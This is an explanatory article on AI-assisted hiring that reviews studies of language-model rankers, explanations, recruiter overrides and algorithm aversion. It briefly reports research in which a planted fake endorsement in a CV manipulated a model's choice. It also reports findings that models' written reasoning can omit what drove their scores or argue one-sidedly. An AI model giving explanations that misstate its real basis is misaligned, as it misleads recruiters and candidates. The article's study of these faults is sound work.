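The argument for a longer list is different when people make the list themselves. In *A Longer Shortlist Increases The Consideration of Female Candidates in Male-Dominant Domains*, Lucas, Berry and colleagues asked people to name candidates for jobs such as technology executive. Across ten studies with 5,741 participants, longer lists led people to consider more women. Because participants thought of the names themselves, the result is more relevant to asking a manager for referrals than to deciding where to cut an AI ranking.

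### Known faults of language models as rankers

Many applicants now write their applications with the same models that employers use to score them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs written before these models were widespread and had language models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for writing quality, the larger models preferred their own by 67 to 82 percentage points, where an 82-point gap means that a model picks its own version 91% of the time.

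In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than those who wrote their own. Models' bias toward their own summaries was weaker when the alternative came from another model, and it sometimes reversed. GPT-4o, for example, favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Instructing GPT-4o to ignore who or what wrote the text cut its bias from 82 points to 61. Adding two much smaller models and taking a majority vote cut it to 30, though models that small could be worse at distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

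The models in this study date from 2024 and were given two summaries, with no job description or work history. Pagan and colleagues used newer models and fuller applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the results a total of 414,000 times. When the scoring model was given only the letter, the largest average gain from using a particular model to write it was 0.45 points out of 10. When the CV was included, that gain was 0.12 points. The strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points with the CV included, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference.

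Small differences still matter near a cut-off. The researchers took the 25 strongest candidates for each job, judged by CV alone, and counted how many lost their place when the letters were also considered. About 8% did even when one model had written every letter, which the researchers attribute to noise in the scores. Another 7.3%, or about two people in 25, lost their place in the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used a better model. Noise therefore displaced about as many candidates as the worst mismatch did. AI wrote all the letters, so the experiment did not test applicants who write their own.

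An employer can reduce the problem by giving cover letters little weight. It should also test its scoring model on the documents it will use. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine models when it was given only cover letters and the least biased when it was given the CV too.

Another fault appears when a model compares candidates side by side. Adding a third candidate shouldn't change which of the other two it chooses, but *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found that it did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One candidate for a nursing job had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and a rival had the reverse. Adding a third candidate with two and five years, worse than the first on both, made the models more likely to choose the first. The effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5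 and in five for GPT-4.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a test outside hiring, in which a commercial model called Jev sorted text into categories. Adding an option changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, or 15% if the new option was a near-copy of an existing one. A similar option took support away from its lookalike, the opposite of the 2024 effect. Employers can't count on knowing who will benefit when another candidate is added, but they can at least merge duplicate records, such as an old and a new CV from the same person, before comparing candidates.

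*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) shows that as the number of options grows, language models increasingly pick those near the start of the list, even when the options are numbered in reverse. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a list of only five candidates, moving a weaker candidate to the start or end changed accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

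Tang and colleagues found that flattering claims did more harm. When they added a made-up recommendation from a chief executive to a weaker CV, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.5%. Its accuracy without such additions also varied widely between tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain. For GPT-4o, the effect disappeared when the best candidate led by two criteria instead of one. This is another reason to distrust distinctions between close candidates.

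Scoring each application in a separate request is a better way to rank 400 candidates than pasting all their CVs into one, because the number and order of the other candidates can't affect the score. Direct comparisons can then help with close calls. Comparing every pair among the 40 applicants nearest the cut-off takes 780 comparisons, versus 79,800 for all 400.

### When not to rank

A ranked list is most useful when there are far more applications than anyone can read and the criteria are matters of degree, such as depth of experience. It also suits sourcing, where nobody has applied yet and the recruiter wants a few good people quickly.

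A pass/fail screen is better for requirements that a candidate either meets or doesn't, such as a nursing licence. Everyone faces the same rule, and a rejected applicant can check whether the employer applied it correctly. It works badly for matters of degree, such as experience. A five-year minimum rejects a person with four years and ten months, however good the rest of the application is.

A screen also does not determine what happens when too many people pass. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), a theoretical paper, distinguishes looking for the best few candidates from stopping at the first few who are good enough.

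If a recruiter stops early, a candidate's place in the pile determines whether anyone reads the application. Recruiters who work that way should shuffle the pile first, because software often sorts it by date or surname.

An unranked pool is better when the recruiter can read every application. Reading thirty applications at three minutes each takes an hour and a half, and a ranking would save little of that time while drawing the recruiter's attention to the top candidates. An unranked pool is also better for a new kind of job, where the employer has no evidence yet that the scores are valid. The recruiter can read the applications in random order, record a judgement on each, and only then look at the tool's scores. This shows the employer how often the tool and the recruiter disagree before anyone relies on the ranking for a vacancy with more applicants.

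## Giving a reason for each candidate's place

When a tool shows only names and scores, recruiters have to guess how it sorted them, and those Fabris and colleagues watched often guessed wrong. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) describes a vendor's dashboard on which the top candidate has an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the people ranked below. Skills might be only part of the grade, but nothing on the screen explains the difference, so a recruiter can't tell whether the ranking is sensible or a mistake.

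### What a tool can show

The simplest reason a tool can give is a line from the application, placed next to the criterion it supports. For Ana, who scored 82 for the project manager's job, the tool might put "ran a 14-month warehouse move" next to planning. A recruiter can find that line in her CV within seconds. Language models sometimes misquote, so the software should search the application for the exact words and drop any quotation it can't find.

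That search confirms that Ana wrote the line, but not that the line is true. The usual tests of a ranking tool don't check whether it is true either. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that ranking metrics measure the order of the candidates, not the truth of the evidence behind it.

A tool can also show how many points each criterion added. These figures are exact for a weighted sum, but the criterion that adds the most points doesn't necessarily explain a candidate's place. Planning gives Ana more than half her points. But suppose the average applicant scores 85 for planning and 40 for industry knowledge. Ana's 90 for planning puts her only 2.5 points ahead of the average applicant, while her 80 for industry knowledge puts her 12 points ahead. Industry knowledge did more to raise her ranking, so the tool should show the average applicant's points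 next to hers.

If the tool uses a model that returns a single match score, it has no separate points to show, and any breakdown is an estimate. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes making that estimate by changing details in a profile and recording how the model's score changes, a method borrowed from economists who study human recruiters.

Gaps and doubts are probably more useful than praise, because a recruiter can ask the candidate about them. If a CV doesn't mention budgets, the tool should report only that, because "she has no budget experience" is a guess.

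Near the cut-off, a comparison with the next candidate is helpful too, because it shows the hiring manager which criterion decided the order.

Finally, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users a shortened version. This appeals to users largely because it reads like a colleague thinking aloud, but it is the hardest kind of reason to check because it mixes facts about the candidate with judgements about what those facts mean.

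### A weak entry and a strong one

Here is an invented entry of a kind that a language model produces easily:

> **Ana, 82% match.** Ana is a strong project manager whose extensive experience and excellent communication skills make her well suited to this role.

A stronger entry for the same candidate might look like this:

| Criterion and weight | Mark | Points | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
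| Planning, 0.5 | 90 | 45 | CV, page 1: "ran a 14-month warehouse move" |
| Industry knowledge, 0.3 | 80 | 24 | CV, page 1: six years at two logistics companies |
| Writing, 0.2 | 65 | 13 | Cover letter only; the CV lists no reports or proposals |

> The tool found no mention of budgets. The dates of her last two jobs overlap by five months, which is worth checking. She scored 10 points higher than Ben (78) on planning, but 3 points lower on each of industry knowledge and writing. Both candidates are in the top band, so their order means little.

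The weak entry could describe Ben just as well, and probably most of the shortlist. It also praises Ana's communication skills although writing is her lowest mark, and a recruiter who saw only that entry could not tell. The strong entry takes longer to read. Reading 40 like it at a minute each would take 40 minutes, though some of that replaces time the recruiter would have spent looking for the same facts.

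Adding explanations doesn't always improve understanding. Kalff and Simbeck recreated the confusing dashboard and showed it to 410 HR managers in Germany. Each manager then saw a second version with one addition: the features that mattered, a "what if" statement about what would change the result, or the tool's general ranking criteria. Managers rated the dashboard higher with any of these additions. The researchers also asked five factual questions about each version, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills.

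On those questions, the general criteria lowered managers' scores by about half a right answer, whether they rated their own knowledge of AI as low, medium or high. The "what if" statements lowered scores among managers who rated their AI knowledge low and made no clear difference to the others. Showing the important features helped only the managers who rated their AI knowledge highly, whose average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 right answers. That group had started unusually low, so chance may account for part of the rise.

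Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness may have lowered the later scores a little. Each version also had only one kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how managers would handle a combined entry like Ana's. An employer could test this by asking its own recruiters a few factual questions about a sample entry, which would be more informative than asking whether they like it.

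### Why a convincing reason can be false

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any score. If it gives the score before the explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the score. Putting the reasoning first is better, but it may still omit something that affected the score. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) identifies characteristics that shifted models' hiring decisions without appearing in their written reasoning. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) shows that a model's decision can contradict its stated reason, and that both can change together while the CV stays the same.

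Suppose Ana polished her CV with the same model the employer uses, and the model favours text it wrote, as Xu and colleagues found. The model will probably give her planning experience as the reason for her place. The experience may be real and the quotation accurate, but part of her lead over Ben would come from the CV's wording, and the recruiter could check every line of the entry without discovering this.

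An employer can test a stated reason by changing the part of the CV it cites. If the tool's stated reason for Ana's planning mark is the warehouse move, someone can delete that line and score her again, and the mark should fall. If it doesn't, either the line wasn't the cause or other lines in her CV support the same mark, and deleting those too will show which. The employer should also try changes that shouldn't affect the mark, such as a new name or plainer wording. Scores vary between identical runs, so the employer should score each version several times.

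Vendors can avoid part of the problem by calculating the score from the stated reason. If the model only marks each criterion and ordinary software calculates the weighted sum, the points in Ana's entry determine her score of 82. They still don't explain why the model gave her 90 for planning rather than 75.

### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Recruiters often have information that the tool doesn't, such as how a candidate came across on the phone. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* that showing people an AI's reasoning made them slightly worse at using what only they knew. A good stated reason would instead help recruiters judge when their own knowledge should outweigh the tool's recommendation.

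In the study, 752 people recruited online played hiring managers. Each invented candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula combined the three scores, giving personality fit the most weight, to determine whether hiring that candidate was correct. Participants and the AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten past decisions.

In the first round of 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had data on personality fit. In the second round of 20, only the participants had it, and the researchers told them so. For every candidate, participants made an initial decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, but never learned which decisions were correct.

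The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first saw only the recommendation, after a message saying the AI was thinking. The second also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw a longer text with three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI, first round | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second round | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
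| Accuracy gained between rounds, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups used the extra trait and became much more accurate. But those who saw reasoning kept following the AI more often and gained less accuracy. The differences in second-round agreement and in accuracy gains are statistically significant but small. Over 20 candidates, people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI less than one extra time, and the largest shortfall in accuracy was about two-thirds of a decision.

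Part of that loss may come from how the researchers measured it. Showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first round, when the AI was better at the task than the participants. A higher starting point leaves a smaller gain, even if participants do equally well in the second round. The rise in agreement doesn't have this problem, so it is the firmer finding.

Deciding alone first did not prevent the effect. The experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect, because all three groups decided alone first. Participants knew exactly what the AI was missing, but that didn't help, so an employer can't rely on a notice such as "this tool has not seen the phone interview" to solve the problem, although one is still worth having.

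For the long version of the reasoning, the researchers asked a model to turn the original into three reasons supporting the decision, written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The result looked like deliberation, although the decision had already been made. The test is realistic because the researchers were imitating products that show users condensed reasoning. However, raw reasoning often contains doubts and changes of mind, which might make people more cautious.

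An example from the appendix shows how one-sided such a text can be. The candidate had the lowest education score and middling experience. The brief reasoning was that this candidate should be rejected because the employer had rejected a past candidate with equal experience and much better education. It left out another past candidate, with that same better education and even less experience, whom the employer had hired. The long version mentioned this hire but explained it away.

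The participants were not working on real vacancies, though around 60% reported some hiring experience. Using three scores and a known right answer made the experiment clean, but the task was very different from reading CVs. Professional recruiters might hold on to their own impressions more firmly, or they might be more easily persuaded by an argument in the language of their trade.

### When the AI adds new information

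An AI interview can give recruiters evidence about a candidate that isn't in the CV. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested the value of this evidence at micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes. Recruiters receive a report that rates each required skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score. The report also indicates whether the candidate may have cheated and links to the recording and transcript.

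In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw only a CV and its keyword-based score and recruiters who also saw the report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

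The recruiters with the report chose people with somewhat lower CV scores but much better skill ratings. This makes sense because the CV scores were bunched near the top and did little to separate the best applicants. Some CVs also overstated applicants' skills. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no ability. An independent developer reviewed 60 of those interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether an applicant had shown a skill.

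That second experiment tested the interview in an ordinary hiring process for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group, and 19 passed in the AI-interview group compared with 12 in the other. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a slight harm to a gain of over 40 points. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics gave a larger and statistically clearer estimate.

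This experiment also changed the pool of candidates recruiters chose from. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting people who were keen enough to complete it. The researchers estimate that candidates spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

The first experiment is better evidence about the report, because everyone in it had completed the interview. But it had only 140 finalists, and a rough 95% range for the benefit runs from 1 to 34 points. Each recruiter also worked in just one group, so some of the gap could come from differences between recruiters.

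Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1. The jobs were junior technical ones, where the researchers expect such reports to help most. A candidate who passes another interview also may not do the job well.

Recruiters mostly followed the ratings and seldom opened the recordings or transcripts to check them. The ratings were apparently good enough for this to work well, but the recruiters would have had little protection against bad ones.

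Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied AI interviews on a much larger scale, with about 67,000 eligible applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

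| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Later outcomes make it less likely that recruiters made more offers simply because they had become more generous, rather than because they were making better decisions. Among people who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI-interviewed group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the rest. According to a 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper, the people hired after AI interviews were also no less productive.

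The likely explanation is that the AI covered more topics, a median of nine per interview compared with the recruiters' five. Jabarian describes this as "improved signal extraction" in Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, where he also cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the more detailed AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

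Recruiters knew whether a person or an AI had conducted each interview, and they appear to have weighed the evidence differently depending on which it was. Among applicants who came in person, the interview score predicted offers less strongly after an AI interview, and the language test predicted them more strongly. This could reflect caution about AI, or just the difference between having a conversation and reading one. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that had hosted it.

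### Does evidence help while argument only persuades?

The hiring studies fit fairly well with the idea that new evidence improves decisions, while added argument mainly persuades people to agree. Chen and colleagues showed participants reasoning that contained no new facts about the candidate, and it drew them towards agreeing with the AI even when they had more information than it did. The micro1 report did contain new facts, and recruiters who saw it chose better finalists.

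Explanations can also help people make better decisions, not just persuade them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only an AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people recovered from its mistakes 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without one.

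Those explanations added no outside facts. The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader who follows the steps can find the faulty one. In hiring, nothing on the page can confirm that "she would adapt quickly to a larger team." If so, a reason's value depends on whether the recruiter can check it, and quotations from a CV are usually easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning.

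Another possible explanation for the hiring results is that people simply move towards an AI's assessment when they see more of it, whatever form it takes. That would help recruiters at micro1, where the AI had conducted an interview they hadn't seen. It would also help a little in the first round of the experiment by Chen and colleagues and do harm in the second, which is roughly what happened. The micro1 recruiters' lack of interest in the recordings fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that they were weighing evidence.

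The existing studies can't separate these possibilities because none of them showed recruiters the same candidates under all four conditions: with new facts, a written argument, both, and neither. Jabarian and Henkel compared two ways of gathering evidence and did not test stated reasons. That evidence works better than argument is therefore a reasonable guess, supported by experiments that differ in their tasks, participants and measures of success.

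It is still a good enough guess to design by, because showing evidence first takes little effort. The tool can put quotations, gaps and doubts next to each name, and keep the model's reasoning text behind a link for anyone investigating a particular score. If the tool has interviewed someone, each rating should link to the exact answer it is based on, because recruiters may well read three sentences even if they won't open a 40-minute recording.

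## Letting recruiters and managers correct the result

A recruiter who finds that a stated reason is wrong needs a way to change the result. The mistake may be a single misread date, or it may be a criterion that doesn't fit the job, which would take too long to correct one candidate at a time.

### Six corrections, from narrow to wide

Broader corrections affect more people the user isn't looking at, so permission to make a correction should depend on its scope.

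| Correction | What it changes now | What the tool keeps for later vacancies | Who may do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a misread fact | One candidate's mark and place | Nothing, but the vendor should hear of the fault | Recruiter |
| Add or remove a candidate | One case | Nothing | Recruiter or hiring manager |
| Move a candidate up or down | The order of this list, but no scores | Nothing | Recruiter or hiring manager |
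| Change a weight | Every score in this vacancy | At most a suggestion for similar jobs | Hiring manager, with the recruiter |
| Rewrite a criterion | Every mark and score in this vacancy | A new template, if the manager approves it | Hiring manager, with the recruiter |
| Stop the process | Everything in this vacancy waits | Nothing | Anyone working on the vacancy |

When a recruiter corrects a fact, such as changing "one year" to "five years", the tool should update the candidate's score as well as the text on the screen. If the tool misread one candidate's dates because she put the day before the month, it has probably misread the dates of everyone else who did so, and the recruiter should be able to have all 400 applications checked for the same error.

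Adding a candidate is safer than removing one, because an extra name adds three minutes of reading for the recruiter, while a removal may end someone's chances. A removal therefore needs a written reason, and an addition perhaps only a short note. When someone adds a name, the list should grow from 40 names to 41. If its length is fixed, the person in 40th place drops out without anyone deciding to remove them.

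Anyone on the team should be able to stop the process, including a junior recruiter who suspects a problem but can't yet say what it is, because an unnecessary pause delays the process by only a few hours. Restarting it, however, needs a decision from a named person.

### What happens when someone changes a weight

Suppose a tool scores candidates on skills and experience, each out of 10, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Candidate A has 9 for skills and 4 for experience, which gives 6.3 + 1.2 = 7.5. Candidate B has 6 and 8, which gives 4.2 + 2.4 = 6.6. The hiring manager decides that experience matters more and changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. A now scores 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0 and B scores 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2, so B ranks above A.

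The manager may have had only A and B in mind, but the change applies to everyone. Here are two more candidates from the same vacancy:

| Candidate | Skills | Experience | Old score | Old place | New score | New place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 1 | 6.0 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 2 | 6.2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 3 | 7.2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 4 | 7.4 | 1 |

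If the manager interviews the top two, C has lost an interview and D has gained one. D has also moved ahead of B. An interface that showed only the new list would hide these changes. Before the manager confirms the change, the tool should show the old and new weights and the old and new place of everyone who moved. With 400 applicants that list is long, so it should start with the people who cross the cut-off. The tool should also flag anyone who has already received a message or a rejection based on the old ranking.

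It also helps to show the manager how close the ranking is. A and B tie when 9w + 4(1 − w) = 6w + 8(1 − w), where w is the weight on skills, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57. A manager who can't say whether the weight should be 0.55 or 0.60 has no basis for ranking one above the other.

Recruiters and managers could misuse this control by changing the weights until a favourite comes out on top. Asking them for a reason that concerns the job and mentions no candidate makes that harder. If a manager's real reason is that B impressed her at a conference, she should move B by hand. That leaves C and D where they were, and the tool records the move as an override.

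### Do people use a tool more when they can correct it?

Vendors have a commercial reason to allow corrections, because they hope to reduce algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* and found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which *Management Science* published in its final form in 2018. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could also use a statistical model based on the same facts, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate estimates earned a bonus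 of up to $5.

Among participants who had to choose between their own estimates and the model's unchanged ones, only 32% chose the model. When participants could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it, and when they could adjust every estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Both of these groups made smaller errors than the people who couldn't change anything, because more of them used the model.

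Study 2 tested how much freedom people need to adjust the model's results. Among 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its results. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Two percentiles is a tiny change, and people given that limit adjusted the results by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

In Study 3, 818 people completed a second round after learning how well they did in the first. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, and 30% of them chose to follow the model without changes in the second round, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it. Part of that gap may be because the people who could not adjust the model made no estimates of their own in the first round, so they never found out how bad they were at estimating.

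The adjustments did not make the model's estimates more accurate. In the first round, people who could change the estimates freely did worse than people who had to accept them. In the second, those who adjusted within the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, those who adjusted freely by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. So accuracy improved because people used the model at all, and limiting their changes kept more of that improvement.

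The effect also occurs with human advisers. In a supplementary study, letting people adjust the estimates raised the share who chose an algorithm's estimates from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. People apparently want some say over any adviser they expect to be wrong sometimes.

The participants were forecasting test scores rather than making hiring decisions. They had no information that the model lacked, every question had a right answer, and no one missed out on a job because of a bad estimate. A two-percentile adjustment also has no real equivalent in hiring, where a tiny change in score near the cut-off determines whether a person gets an interview.

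### Replications and weaker results

The basic finding has held up fairly well in similar laboratory tasks. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. The share of participants who chose the model was 51% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged and 74% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes.

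They also showed half the participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The charts barely affected the choice, with 64% of those who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and people saw the charts only once. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that stated reasons alone will win recruiters over.

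Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, repeated the earlier experiment on two online platforms and added a different kind of control, over how the model was made. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its inputs did not, and having both kinds of control was no better than having one. Cheng's later *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes the results as only partly confirming the original finding and reports problems reproducing it. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports a successful replication, and again influence over the inputs did much less than the power to change the output.

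If that carries over to hiring, moving a name up the list is the correction most likely to make a recruiter happy with the tool, but rewriting a bad criterion does far more for the 360 people below the cut-off. A vendor that tracks only satisfaction and usage will build the first and neglect the second. Some evidence from business forecasting points the other way. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which control over the choice of model and its settings made users more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards. The review also finds that people don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. Offering a hiring manager three or four tested sets of weights would make use of that skill.

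It is uncertain how much aversion to algorithms there is to overcome. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, though less so when they are experts or when the alternative is their own judgement. Both exceptions apply to an experienced recruiter. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, treat the choice to use an algorithm as a trade-off in which people give up some control for a better outcome. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) reports a modest average effect size of 0.23 across 32 experiments on all kinds of remedies for aversion.

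The most useful warning comes from *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), which gave the student-ranking task to 292 people, mostly at a Swiss technical university. Participants chose between estimates from the algorithm and equally accurate ones from another person. Two-thirds chose the algorithm even when they couldn't change its estimates, and letting them adjust the estimates increased that share by only seven percentage points. It also made the final answers slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates they received, but they corrected the worst ones slightly less often than the others, and by smaller amounts.

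### Managers who overruled a hiring test

None of those experiments involved a real vacancy. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, working paper 2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018) used records from 15 firms hiring for the same kind of routine service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test at one location after another. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked.

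Half of the workers who quit or were dismissed left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the researchers used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire. With the test in place, new hires stayed about 25% longer. Managers were free to ignore the test, so this improvement is not evidence for taking people out of the decision.

The researchers then compared managers by how often they went against the ratings. They counted one exception for every pairing of a hired applicant with a higher-rated applicant who was not hired. They divided that count by the most exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. For example, a manager might have four jobs to fill from a pool of 10 greens and 5 yellows. Hiring two of each passes over eight greens for each of the two yellows, which makes 16 exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made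 40, so the exception rate is 40%. The average across real pools was 22%.

Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. In a sample of 91,000 hires by 445 managers, stays were 6% to 7% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher. The researchers calculate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely overruled the test than at one whose managers often did.

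The result could have several innocent explanations, and the paper addresses most of them. The data don't include job offers, so a manager may have hired a yellow applicant only because the greens turned the job down. But the result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where that is less likely. To test whether the greens in some pools were unusually weak, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

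The researchers also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, a gain for which managers might have accepted shorter stays. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and the estimates are imprecise.

The study did not randomly assign how often managers overruled the test, so those who overruled it often may differ from the others in other ways. The finding also concerns averages, so many individual exceptions may have been excellent decisions.

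### When the person knows better

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an employer can't judge an override by looking at it. A manager values a candidate at

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is what the candidate is worth to the firm, b is anything else the manager likes or wrongly believes to matter, and k is the weight on b, between 0 and 1. A manager with good private information about a will overrule the test often, and so will a manager with a high k. Both produce the same entry in the log. Only the later performance of many hires can separate them.

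Managers probably had little private information in the jobs studied, because each worker did one simple task alone and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. The paper says that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled work, and cites research in which expert reviewers saw quality in scientific proposals that CVs and other measures did not capture. A meta-analysis of 74 studies, discussed in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), similarly found that combining people with AI tended to help where people alone did better than the AI alone, and to hurt where the AI alone did better.

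Recruiters and hiring managers often know more than the tool. A recruiter may have learned on the phone that a two-year gap was military service. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants became much more accurate by using a trait hidden from the AI.

This suggests that limits should depend on the kind of correction. A cap on overrides is the closest thing in hiring to the limits that Dietvorst and colleagues found to work, and Hoffman and colleagues mention it as an option. But a cap makes no sense for factual errors. If the tool misread 15 CVs, the recruiter should fix all 15. A cap is easier to defend when the user agrees with every fact on the screen but prefers a different order. Even then, asking for a second opinion after the third or fourth such change is probably better than blocking further changes, because the tool may be wrong about the job and the manager right each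 time.

### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Many products ask users to rate a suggestion with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and use the ratings to choose later candidates. This is quick, and it can teach a tool things nobody thought to put into the criteria, but the rating doesn't include the user's reason. In the terms of the model above, a tool that learns from these ratings learns to predict U rather than a, which is what the employer wants.

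Suppose a shortlist has 40 equally suitable people, half of whom have taken a career break. The recruiter has a mild prejudice against breaks and gives a thumbs-up to 12 of the 20 people without one and 6 of the 20 with one. The tool learns this pattern and fills three-quarters of the next list with people who have had no break. The recruiter approves people at the same rates as before, 18 of the 30 without a break and 3 of the 10 with one. People with a career break now make up a seventh of the approvals, down from a third, even though the recruiter's prejudice has not changed.

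The tool now has 21 new approvals that seem to confirm what it learned. It gets no feedback on the people it left out, so nothing in the data will reveal the mistake. Because women take more career breaks than men, the employer may also be discriminating by sex, even if the tool has never had access to applicants' sex. And if the vendor pools feedback across a company, one recruiter's dislike affects vacancies that recruiter has never worked on.

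The simplest protection is to have the tool write out what it has learned as a proposed rule that a manager can accept or refuse. Most managers would refuse a rule like "Prefer candidates without career breaks" if they saw it written down. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant already proposes changes to the qualifications this way. The method fails when the tool's model has learned a pattern that can't be put into a sentence. Such a pattern shouldn't affect rankings until someone has tested how it affects different groups of applicants.

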